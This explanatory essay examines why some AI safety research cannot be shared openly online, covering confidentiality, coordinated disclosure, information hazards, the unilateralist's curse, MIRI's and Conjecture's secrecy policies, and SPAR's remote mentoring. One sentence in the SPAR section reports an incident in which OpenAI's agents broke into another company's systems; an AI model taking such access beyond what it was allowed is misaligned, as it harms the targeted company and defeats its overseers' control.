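# Confidentiality, trust and hazardous information as limits on open online AI safety research

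## Why some safety research cannot be shared freely online

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Alignment research is the part concerned with getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intended. Companies, universities and government institutes do much of this work. Since at least 2020, volunteers, most of whom have never met, have also done a good deal of it over the internet.

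Some safety research is hard to do openly online. Certain experiments need models that a company has not released. Some findings reveal flaws that attackers could exploit until someone fixes them, and a few results could help a person cause mass harm no matter when they are published.

### How open online research works

EleutherAI is probably the clearest example of open online AI research. It began in July 2020 as an effort to build a public counterpart to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and it operates as a server on Discord, a chat platform. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group works. Anyone can join without formal membership and read every channel except a few private ones for administration and moderation. Someone with an idea usually tries it alone, then recruits volunteers in the chat, then asks for a share of the group's computing power. Nearly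 all discussion happens in writing, so newcomers can search the history, including failed experiments, and pick up a task. The group used this process to produce GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest English language model open to the public at its release.

Other programmes take in many beginners. Apart Research runs weekend research contests (hackathons) on AI safety and had counted more than 5,000 participants across 45 events by November 2025. In August 2025 EleutherAI ran an online summer programme with no budget. More than 500 people applied, the organisers accepted 142, and 99 were still active at the end. The programme produced at least four workshop papers. According to *Running the Bogota hub*, an organiser's account of one site of an Apart hackathon, 25 of the 33 people who attended handed in a report, though most had never done safety research before.

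Open online safety research depends on being easy to join. Participants do not need a degree or have to travel, and Apart chooses whom to support further by what they produce. The research also depends on many people checking it, since strangers who read the code and data find mistakes that a small team would miss. Phang and colleagues borrow the open-source programmers' maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Finally, it depends on free copying, because volunteers can only extend models and datasets that they can download.

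EleutherAI's members admit that working openly has drawbacks. Volunteers drift away, and outsiders sometimes publish the group's ideas first. Phang and colleagues also concede that EleutherAI can weigh the risks of a major release but cannot scrutinize every chat message as closely, and relies on community norms there. Other volunteer groups have been less open. BigScience, a large collaboration on language models, worked in an invitation-only chat, and LAION, which builds public datasets, kept a second, private server for much of its early-stage research.

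### Three reasons to restrict

Those who hold a model or a finding may keep it from an open online group for quite different reasons, and it is useful to ask what would end the restriction.

**Confidentiality** comes from a contract, usually a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which a person promises not to pass on what a company shows them. The company can lift it at any time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The public evaluation left out details of that checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, though METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. For its May 2026 risk report on Anthropic, Google,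 Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use.

**Security sensitivity** lasts until somebody fixes the flaw. Suppose a volunteer finds that an odd string of text makes a bank's chatbot reveal customer records. Posting it at once would give thieves a working method, but she can tell the bank and publish after the repair, when other engineers can still learn from it and thieves gain very little. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. It works less well for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair the copies on other people's machines.

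Some information is **hazardous** in itself. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is dangerous in the hands of anyone able to build the virus, and neither a company's permission nor a software update changes that. A good vaccine may one day make the sequence harmless, but nobody can predict when.

There can be three reasons not to share a single document. A company's unpublished test of whether its model helps people make pathogens might contain trade secrets, a way around the model's safeguards and a usable laboratory method. Even if the company waived the secrets and fixed the safeguards, it would still have reason to withhold the method.

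### The arithmetic of leaks

Whatever the reason for secrecy, each additional person who knows the secret adds risk. Let *n* people hold it, and let each of them independently leak it with probability *p*. One person keeps quiet with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each person with access to confidential research independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 4.9% with five people, 50% with 69 and 87% with 200.

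| Chance that one person leaks | 5 people | 20 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | over 99.9% |

Open research is good at catching mistakes, and the same formula applies. If each reader has a 1% chance of spotting an error in a piece of code, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of 200 readers will spot it. Adding readers makes errors more likely to be found and secrets more likely to leak, because one person is enough for either.

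*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) offers a check on the 1% figure. It uses the same formula to model whether large conspiracies could stay hidden, counting both deliberate and accidental leaks. Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, and got values between about 4 in a million and 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. He chose assumptions that would keep these estimates low, such as counting all 30,000 of the agency's staff as people who knew about PRISM. The probability that a group of 200 people leaks a secret within ten years is about 38% on his highest estimate and under 1% on his lowest. His cases involve government employees with careers to lose. Volunteers who have signed nothing probably leak more readily, but how much more is a guess. Grimes concludes that secrets survive mostly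 because few people know them, and much less because those people are unusually discreet.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that leaks are independent. If 200 people keep their material on one shared server, a single break-in exposes it, and that risk is much the same for five users as for 200. Leaks can also come in clusters, as when colleagues quit together over the same grievance, which makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives. When people differ, the formula can instead give too low a figure. If 199 careful members each have a 0.1% probability of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Adding one careless member with a 50% probability raises it to 59%. An impostor who joined in order to take the material has a probability near 100%, and easy entry lets him in. Removing people is also risky, since Grimes expects rapid removals to cause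 panic and disunity among those who remain.

After a leak, the holder cannot get the copies back. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that someone posted the model on the forum 4chan a week later, that users put copies on public code-sharing sites, that Meta sent takedown requests, and that one programmer got a mid-sized version running on a laptop. A press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), says that Meta's vetting seems to have been minimal. Stricter vetting would have made a leak less likely, but Meta still could not have recovered copies that strangers had already saved.

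### Information hazards

The third reason for restriction is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition covers a company's risk that a rival will learn its methods, and even a burglar's risk that the police will learn his address, so it would include both trade secrets and unrepaired flaws. Here "hazard" has the narrower sense of danger to the public that outlasts any contract or repair.

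Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can do harm, and three of them are important for online work. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, or proof that something is possible, which may be enough for a capable person to work out the rest. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that has already been published. Adversaries have to search through many ways of doing harm, and public discussion of society's worst weaknesses shortens that search.

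Open groups can take some precautions against data hazards. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safeguards for an open event in April 2026. The organisers would check submissions for information hazards before publication and hold back code and data that made misuse easier. They also ruled out proposed topics that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures. Ruling out topics is likely the most valuable of these precautions, because a check before publication comes too late for an idea hazard. By then the team members already know the idea, and they may be strangers to the organisers and to each other.

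Secrecy can also make matters worse. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea show an adversary that it is worth having, and he recalls that Peter Wright's rather dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He does not claim that every information hazard should be kept secret. He sets aside how the harms compare with the benefits of knowing, a question on which people of good will disagree.

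### The unilateralist's curse

When members of a group disagree about whether to publish something and any of them can do so alone, it is likely to be published even if most of them are against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy, so they pieced the mechanism together and printed it.

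In the model, every member of the group wants what is best for the world. Each member estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. One such estimate is enough for publication, so the most optimistic member decides for everybody.

Suppose publication would do harm, with a value of −1 on a scale where the typical error in judging that value (one standard deviation) is 1. A person acting alone will wrongly judge it beneficial about 16% of the time. With *p* = 16% in the leak formula, a group of four publishes about half the time, and a group of twenty about 97% of the time, even if nobody is careless or disloyal. As the group grows, its *average* estimate becomes more accurate, but its *highest* estimate tends to be further above the true value.

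The unilateralist's curse is reversed when a release needs unanimous approval. With four reviewers, the most pessimistic one decides, and a result with a true value of +1 is withheld about half the time. A company that requires many sign-offs should expect to withhold too much.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which a person who could act alone should become less ready to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. Members of a group might pool their reasoning, vote, defer to an existing institution or demand a stronger case before acting. In one version of the model, a member of a pair should publish only if her estimate exceeds 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that the curse is not a general flaw in collective action, since agents who know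 they are fallible can allow for it. That is correct, but they need a rough idea of how many others could act, which nobody on a public server knows. Pooling the reasoning has a worse problem, because telling the others may itself be the disclosure in dispute.

The strongest objection comes from history, and Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves. Much of what people now consider progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with his clearance would presumably have voted against him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards independence did them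 good. The objection carries most weight where the secret protects an institution from criticism, as in Ellsberg's case. It carries much less for a method of causing mass harm, where a mistake is permanent and the people who build defences can usually learn the method in private.

An organization that wants to do restricted research with outsiders has to decide what to withhold. A company can show them only a model's answers, some of its inner workings, or all of them. Because it no longer offers easy entry, the organization also needs a way to establish trust in the people it admits. Finally, it has to decide whether they must work on site. A contract binds people at home as well as in an office, but a screen at home is much easier to photograph.

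## MIRI and Conjecture: alignment ideas kept secret

Two organisations have tried to keep their alignment ideas private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then based in Berkeley, California, announced its policy in 2018, and Conjecture, a start-up in London, published its own in 2022. Both worried that research meant to make AI safe would also help other people build more powerful AI sooner. Bostrom would class this risk as an idea hazard.

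### MIRI's policy of 2018

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that no prominent group had done this before. It quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought the step useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

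The research was largely theoretical. Soares described its aim as "deconfusion", which roughly means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI had already published work of this kind, such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. From 2017 it also looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of many small corrections that developers use to train neural networks. It hoped to find a kind of AI that people could understand from the start. The work needed mathematicians and programmers and did not depend on any company's unreleased model.

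Soares's main worry was that nobody could tell in advance which insights would make AI more capable. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation but does nothing to make computers faster, and he wrote that MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they were like that. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but machine learning grew out of it. Soares could not say which his own results would resemble, so he wanted to delay releasing them, possibly for a very long time.

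He also thought that secrecy helped people think. Many of MIRI's researchers held back from ideas they had not yet checked, because an insight might turn out to be dangerous. They reported that their brainstorming went further in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them tell colleagues about an idea first and check whether it was dangerous only before a wider release. These are self-reports from people who favoured the policy, but the effect is plausible, and it would help even if every idea proved harmless.

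Finally, Soares thought that few people would miss the material. Writing for outsiders took time, and most machine learning researchers had no use for half-formed theory. He compared MIRI's notes to the laboratory journals of Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

The first argument and the last are in some tension, since ideas that nobody can use are not very dangerous. Soares would answer that they might become useful later. But he conceded that this mattered less if existing methods were already close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. By its 2024 strategy update, MIRI had moved towards that view. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had led some of its staff to think that world-destroying AI might need few or no new algorithms. By Soares's own reasoning,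 this shift weakens the case for keeping theory secret.

### What secrecy cost MIRI

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge recruits, and other researchers would lose insights that could speed up their work. Visitors and remote scholars would see less and so give less useful criticism. Donors would have less information, and keeping work secret would take effort. He planned to make up for some of the lost recruiting and was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He wrote that MIRI would probably bear the remaining drawbacks in full.

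Under the policy, anyone who wanted to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting had to be in Berkeley. Soares did not ask recruits for a doctorate or previous research experience, so the formal requirements were about as low as an online collective's, but MIRI got to know people in person. It ran summer fellowships, which took 30 people in 2018. It also invited programmers to workshops lasting four and a half days, and held eight of these in 2019. MIRI credited its programmes with a good number of hires. Outside researchers who cared about the same problems could write to MIRI, but Soares suggested they might consider joining the team.

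Money turned out to be less of a problem than he had feared. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports $4.38 million that year from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy alone, and MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser. Unlike a small donor reading a website, a large foundation can ask its questions in private.

Soares wrote in the same update that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He also said that they were moving too slowly, although two years earlier he had expected secrecy to make the work significantly faster on net.

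This does not show that secrecy caused the failure. The problem may have been too hard, and MIRI's leaders were just as gloomy about most of the alignment proposals that other groups had published. But because the work stayed private, outsiders could not examine it to learn which of Soares's three explanations was right, and they could unknowingly repeat the same attempt. The data Clark had hoped for therefore included MIRI's verdict but not the evidence behind it.

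MIRI's researchers still published some theory in 2020, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of describing an agent and its surroundings. Much of this work belonged to the Agent Foundations programme. Years later a MIRI employee said, as a personal opinion, that the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in the wider field. An employee is not a neutral judge, but other people could read these ideas and argue about them, unlike the ones MIRI kept secret.

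The policy seems to have faded along with the research it covered. In December 2020 most of MIRI's work was still nondisclosed by default. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI puts policy and communications ahead of research, promises to communicate results better, and does not mention nondisclosure. That summer the researcher Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had also closed the Agent Foundations team.

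### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture grew partly out of EleutherAI, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had helped to found both. EleutherAI published by default but always allowed exceptions. When Conjecture opened in 2022, Leahy wrote that EleutherAI would not, for example, release a model of unprecedented size. He had found hazardous ideas hard to handle in a public chat, so he wanted Conjecture to keep ideas private at first, while it decided whether to publish them.

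Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) turns this into a procedure. It applies only to information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, not to information that is merely embarrassing or commercially awkward. The policy covers code or theories for training networks faster, and also the fact that Conjecture is interested in a published technique, because that interest might draw others to it.

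Every project belongs to one of three classes.

| Class | Who may know | How it becomes more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, always including the coordinator | Every member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Specified groups, for example Conjecture and another safety organisation | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
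| Public | Anyone | Already open, and Conjecture assumes it can never take the information back |

Leahy is the coordinator and has access to every secret and private project. He and the project's leader choose a project's class when it begins. Any staff member can ask for a project to start as a secret, and Leahy must justify a refusal. Conjecture prefers to classify whole projects or code repositories, even though this hides more than necessary, because a few large secrets are easier to keep track of than a hundred small ones.

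Closing a project under these rules is much easier than opening it. If each member would independently agree to a release 90% of the time, a team of five would agree unanimously about 59% of the time, and a team of fifteen only 21%. Requiring unanimity guards against the unilateralist's curse, and Conjecture acknowledges that its policy leans conservative. Before the final step to publication, it planned to consult outside researchers, which would add to the number of people who knew the information. Those it was considering included Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher.

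Conjecture shares secrets internally only with staff who need to know them. Staff may tell colleagues that they work on a secret project, but nothing more, and ideally only people with a reason to know are told how many secrets exist. To add someone to a project, a member speaks to the project leader and then gives everyone already on the list a chance to object. Leahy settles any dispute and can veto even a unanimous choice. The rules are strict because each additional person makes a leak more likely. Conjecture put the chance that 30 people, each 99% reliable, would all keep its secrets at 74%.

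Conjecture also asks staff to be honest about having secrets, which it calls "meta-honesty". If asked directly, they should say that they are following a policy that hides things and explain why. They should not volunteer this, and the accompanying advice is to talk about other work wherever possible. An outsider can therefore learn that the policy exists, but usually not whether it applies to the subject under discussion.

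Conjecture's staff sign non-disclosure agreements, and an intentional leak means immediate dismissal, even for senior leaders. The company promises leniency for honest mistakes because it wants people to report them early. It also takes the strain of secrecy seriously. Most of its employees were young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues, and a lonely or stressed person is more likely to talk. One suggested remedy is to add a trusted friend to the people allowed to know about a project, but to describe it to them only in general terms.

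Conjecture wants people to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, since messages leave copies and shared documents keep their editing history. This is probably the hardest of its rules to combine with online research, because a group that avoids written records has no searchable history like EleutherAI's and must introduce each new member to its work through conversation.

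Conjecture hoped the policy would make cooperation with other organisations easier. Two groups with similar rules could talk more freely, because each would know what the other might pass on. On a joint project, both coordinators would have access, and the two sides would agree on a trusted person to settle disputes about publication. Conjecture admitted the arrangement rested mostly on reputation, but thought this was enough while the field was small. It designed the rules to prevent accidental leaks and left defence against spies to other policies.

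The policy was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026. It records what the company intended in July 2022, when it planned to review the rules every quarter, but it does not show how closely staff have followed them since.

### Should alignment researchers publish?

MIRI and Conjecture had policies on keeping alignment ideas secret, but most alignment researchers did not. Researchers disagreed most sharply about whether to publish work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do. Understanding a network may make it possible to check that it is safe, but may also make it easier to improve.

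Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, suspect that the benefits of interpretability for safety and for capabilities grow together. Interpretability had led to very few capability gains by then, but perhaps only because it was not yet good enough to be useful for anything. They recommend "differential publishing", in which researchers first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely.

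Part of the worry came from H3, a design for language models that some people saw as a product of interpretability research. Chan, commenting on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, recalled that H3 had helped start the discussion, though he did not think it should change many minds either way. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University site, gives better evidence that understanding models leads to improving them. It credits years of study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, with numerous fundamental improvements. The essay uses this history to argue for more such work, but someone who wants AI to progress slowly could use it to argue for keeping the work secret.

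Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers for their opinions. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, opposed secrecy. He wanted a large field that included academics, even those who were excited about making AI more powerful, and he thought that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse it. He thought newcomers in particular should worry less, because a first project without a mentor will almost never produce a real advance. He added that if publishing research would do harm, the researcher should probably have chosen a different project. Stephen Casper agreed with that last point and noted that many methods for making networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, so there is less reason to keep them secret.

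Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher, thought that truly understanding a language model would mean being able to write one by hand, and that such knowledge would very likely bring large gains in capability. Because the field had no safe way to discuss it across organisations, he suggested vetting and NDAs, or at least promises of secrecy kept as a matter of honour. Soares said that if he had "magic coordination powers" he would create a large interpretability community that shared everything internally and nothing with the wider world.

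The disagreement is mainly about how often alignment research produces something that capabilities researchers would not soon find anyway. Nanda's case is convincing for ordinary work, where criticism and new people bring immediate benefits and the danger is speculative. For the remaining cases, a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post sensibly argued that researchers should hold back a particular result if they strongly suspect it advances capabilities, but that interpretability as a whole does not call for caution. Researchers following this rule would still need someone to ask about a suspect result.

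### Proposals for a private research space

This was hardest for people outside the organisations. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, the independent researcher who writes as porby imagined someone who finds a trick for training models much faster, thinks it may help with alignment, and has no trusted contacts in the field. Posting the trick could do harm, but keeping it secret would waste it.

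In September 2022 porby proposed a shared system that anyone could submit work to but few could read. Readers would need approval and would be bound to secrecy by contract, and those with the widest access would tell researchers when their projects overlapped. He then asked roughly a dozen people in the field what they thought of the idea. Most thought it might be useful if it was widely adopted, but it did not solve a problem any of them had, and nobody was enthusiastic about coordinating it. He also expected that employees of large organisations would submit only what they were willing to publish openly.

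In January 2023, Roman Leventov asked whether private research had already made independent safety work ineffective. He thought outsiders might be studying outdated models without knowing whether their findings applied to newer ones. He proposed that a safety laboratory, or preferably a consortium of several, let outsiders into its internal workspace. They would be unpaid and would sign an NDA, a non-compete agreement and a limit on publishing. In a reply to porby, he argued that one common space would take coordinators much less effort than a system of graded permissions.

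Leventov raised the main objections himself. Few academics would sign, because they need to publish, and every extra member would add to the risk of a leak. porby had pointed out that companies might also regard anyone who had read the confidential material as legally tainted. A consortium of safety groups would also do little about outdated models, since it could share only what its members owned. It would mainly be useful for sharing ideas, and for that it would still have to decide whom to let in.

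*A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* proposes a simpler answer, a single organisation for the best researchers that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside". It says MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this role. A single organisation avoids negotiations over access but concentrates the field on fewer research directions, and MIRI's main one failed.

### Does secrecy of ideas need an office?

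Office security protects ideas much less than it protects paper, computers and models, because people still know the ideas when they leave. Conjecture warns staff against bragging to romantic partners, which a secure office can't prevent. Its lists of people who know a secret can include outsiders, and its proposed reviewers worked elsewhere.

MIRI's own experience points the same way, though less clearly. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed its Berkeley office in 2020, MIRI moved largely to rural areas and relied more on remote work, while keeping most of its research secret. It managed without the office, but many of its researchers lived together in small groups and reported surprisingly large benefits. MIRI described these as faster feedback and quicker changes of direction, and did not mention better secrecy.

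Outsiders cannot easily judge how well either organisation kept its secrets. If an idea never appears in public, the rules may have worked, or nobody may have wanted the idea. Small groups at least have fewer people who could leak, and people who have known each other for years can better guess who will keep quiet.

An unknown volunteer is therefore at a disadvantage wherever she lives. When a newcomer asked porby how to get feedback on possibly dangerous ideas, he replied that he had dropped a few lines of research because they might be dangerous. Otherwise, he recommended getting to know people in the field, perhaps through a programme such as AI Safety Camp or SERI MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced mentors.

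## SPAR: safety research by people who have not met

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, gives unknown volunteers the kind of introduction that porby recommended, without requiring them to travel. Participants work online and part-time for about three months on a research project under an experienced mentor. Most mentors have never met the people they take on, so the programme is a good test of how much trust strangers can build at a distance and how much trust a research project needs.

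### How the programme works

*Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, an early SPAR announcement, describes a student programme run by groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024 to bring people into AI safety, later took it over and expanded it quickly. In spring 2025 it had more than 160 researchers on at least 45 projects (SPAR, 2025). That autumn, by Kairos's count, 309 mentees in 55 countries worked on 80 projects, or about four to a project. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects.

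Demand has grown faster still. Kairos (2026) reports 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one in every ten to twelve applicants if each person applied once. Many applicants cited recent events, such as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Kairos adds that it received many more weak applications than before, but also more strong ones.

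SPAR sorted its spring 2026 projects into overlapping areas. About 58 dealt with alignment, testing models or keeping untrusted models under control, about 45 with policy and 18 with mechanistic interpretability. About 21 dealt with security and 11 with biosecurity, which was a new area that round. The mentors came from organisations including Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and MIRI, though some took part in a personal capacity. Mentors normally need about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student, while mentees need none.

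Applications for that round were open from 17 December to 14 January, applicants heard back in the first week of February, and projects ran from 16 February to 16 May. Mentees work between 5 and 20 hours a week and mentors between 2 and 10. The round ends with a Demo Day, an online conference where teams show posters and give short talks. For the Demo Day on 13 December 2025, *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) announced more than 90 projects and a career fair with METR and other possible employers.

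Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes, of which SPAR is the largest. Some of them would surely have found such jobs anyway. Kairos thinks a large fraction would not have, but this is its own assessment of its programmes.

### How mentors judge strangers

Each mentor decides what the application asks and whom to accept, and SPAR lets mentors reject every applicant. An applicant who writes as yeedrag described the process in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). For the autumn 2025 round, yeedrag filled in a general form, applied to five projects and wrote essays for the three that had questions. Two mentors then each interviewed yeedrag for half an hour about the essays and the project. SPAR asked for no references. The process took about nine hours, and yeedrag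 put the acceptance rate at around 18%.

An essay shows that the applicant has read about the problem and can say something sensible about it. It was never strong evidence of research ability, and it is presumably weaker now that a language model can write a fluent one in seconds. Essays also take a long time to read. SPAR told applicants that its most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five. At ten minutes each, reading 249 applications would take more than 41 hours, which is over four weeks of work for a mentor giving the most time SPAR expects. Kairos has started automating much of its screening, which saves time but makes a polished, empty application more likely to get through.

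Past work is better evidence, because a finished paper or a working program shows that somebody completed something. But when several people worked on it, the mentor cannot easily tell who did what, and beginners, whom SPAR wants to attract, may have no past work to show.

In an interview the mentor can ask why the applicant chose one method over another, and an applicant repeating someone else's answer usually struggles by the second or third question. When yeedrag applied to Astra, another fellowship, a Google DeepMind researcher asked about a research proposal in the application that yeedrag had not thought about for some time. Half an hour of questions can show whether someone understands the work, but is much less likely to show whether they will still be doing it in April.

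Test tasks look more objective, but nobody can tell from an unwatched test who or what wrote the code. MATS, the in-person programme that porby knew as SERI MATS, used a timed, unsupervised online coding test that banned AI assistance. yeedrag scored the full 600 and got no offer, but knew of people admitted with 500 or even 480. The mentors seem to have treated the score as a rough filter, which is sensible for an unwatched test. Astra's test was more like research, giving applicants five hours to form hypotheses on a topic, run experiments and prepare a half-hour talk on the results. This reveals much more about judgement, but few volunteers would give up most of a day for an unpaid, part-time place.

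MATS and Astra also asked each applicant for two references. A referee can describe things no test measures, such as how an applicant reacts when an experiment fails, and puts their own name to the description. References are less useful for applicants from outside the usual universities and companies, because nobody on the panel has heard of their referees. SPAR can hardly require references when it recruits people with no research record in 55 countries.

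The best evidence about a participant is their work, which mentors see only after choosing them. SPAR requires regular written reports, and mentors see their teams every week. Suppose that, of 1,000 newcomers, 700 are reliable and meet a weekly deadline 95% of the time, 299 are unreliable and meet it 60% of the time, and one is an impostor who never misses. After twelve weeks, on average, about 378 reliable people and fewer than one unreliable person will have met every deadline. So will the impostor, whose share of the remaining group has risen from one in 1,000 to about one in 380. Steady output is therefore excellent evidence against unreliability, but not against someone who is behaving well on purpose.

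Selection can also reject people by mistake. SPAR first told yeedrag that all the projects had rejected the application. Both interviewers had wanted to accept and got in touch, surprised by the rejection, and Kairos corrected the mistake. Applicants rejected in the same way would never have found out if their mentors had not written to them.

### Trust built in stages

A mentor can learn little about a stranger from any single check, so a careful mentor can start them on something small and extend trust based on the results. SPAR does not prescribe this approach, but its format suits it.

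The first task might be to reproduce a published result on a model that anyone can download. The mentor can check the attempt against the known answer in minutes, and a failure wastes a few evenings. Next the mentee gets permission to change the team's code. A careless change can break things, but the team can undo it with version control. Co-authorship is riskier because a fabricated or badly wrong result would also appear under the mentor's name. A recommendation comes last, after the mentor has watched the mentee work for months, and it puts the mentor's reputation at risk with colleagues who may rely on it when hiring.

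Programmes report the later stages more readily than the early ones. SPAR says most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, and that many mentors invite their mentees back or hire them. Apart Research's hackathons act as a first stage for its fellowship, and its *About* page lists more than 8,700 hackathon participants and more than 100 fellows, or roughly one fellow for every 87 participants. Most people who stop after a weekend probably do so by choice, but the ratio suggests how many people a first stage can take in when it costs the organisers so little.

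Normally only a newcomer's mentor knows their record. Kairos is testing a shared database, Talent Commons, in which organisations exchange information about participants and applicants. This would help a good mentee whose mentor knows few employers. Candidates can see their profiles, add to them or opt out, which is fair to them, but anyone with a bad record could opt out too.

### What a bad match costs

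SPAR can take chances on people largely because its teams mostly study models that anyone can download or pay to use, along with published papers, laws and policies. Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing power and paid access to commercial models. SPAR normally turns down laboratory work because the programme is remote. The project topics are public too, and Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* used public project lists to compare the research themes of SPAR, MATS and two other programmes.

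A mentee who passes on a project's files usually reveals something the team was about to publish. Rivals might use the idea first, or someone might run up a bill on the project's account, though the size of the grant limits how much they can spend. The most common loss is probably a mentor's time. A mentor who gives five hours a week to a team of four for thirteen weeks spends about 16 hours on each member, and much less of that time is lost if a member disappears in the third week.

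The leak formula for secrets still applies to such a team, but a leak would do almost no damage. Some security and biosecurity projects could be exceptions, because they may produce a dangerous finding. The ordinary selection process isn't designed to test whether a mentee could keep such a finding secret.

### Experiments on trust at a distance

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people who have never met can come to trust each other. Most used social dilemmas, games in which a group does best if everyone cooperates but each player can earn more by not cooperating.

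Elena Rocco ran one of the earliest such experiments on electronic groups, reported in *Cooperative Efforts in Electronic Contexts* (1996). Groups of six, mostly strangers, played 28 rounds, with discussion breaks after rounds 10, 15 and 20. Three groups talked face to face for ten minutes in each break. Six groups had half an hour to talk on an email list. Three more also used email, but had met the day before for a classic team-building exercise.

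The groups that talked in person cooperated steadily from the first discussion to the end. Those that had met the day before cooperated steadily from the second discussion, and Rocco blamed the delay on their inexperience with email. In the groups that only ever used email, cooperation collapsed. They reached agreements, but after each discussion one or two players broke them, others retaliated, and some groups eventually made formal agreements to stop cooperating. But the email groups were better at solving the puzzle. They considered more options and found the best strategy in the first discussion, while the face-to-face groups let a few people dominate and settled on the first proposal.

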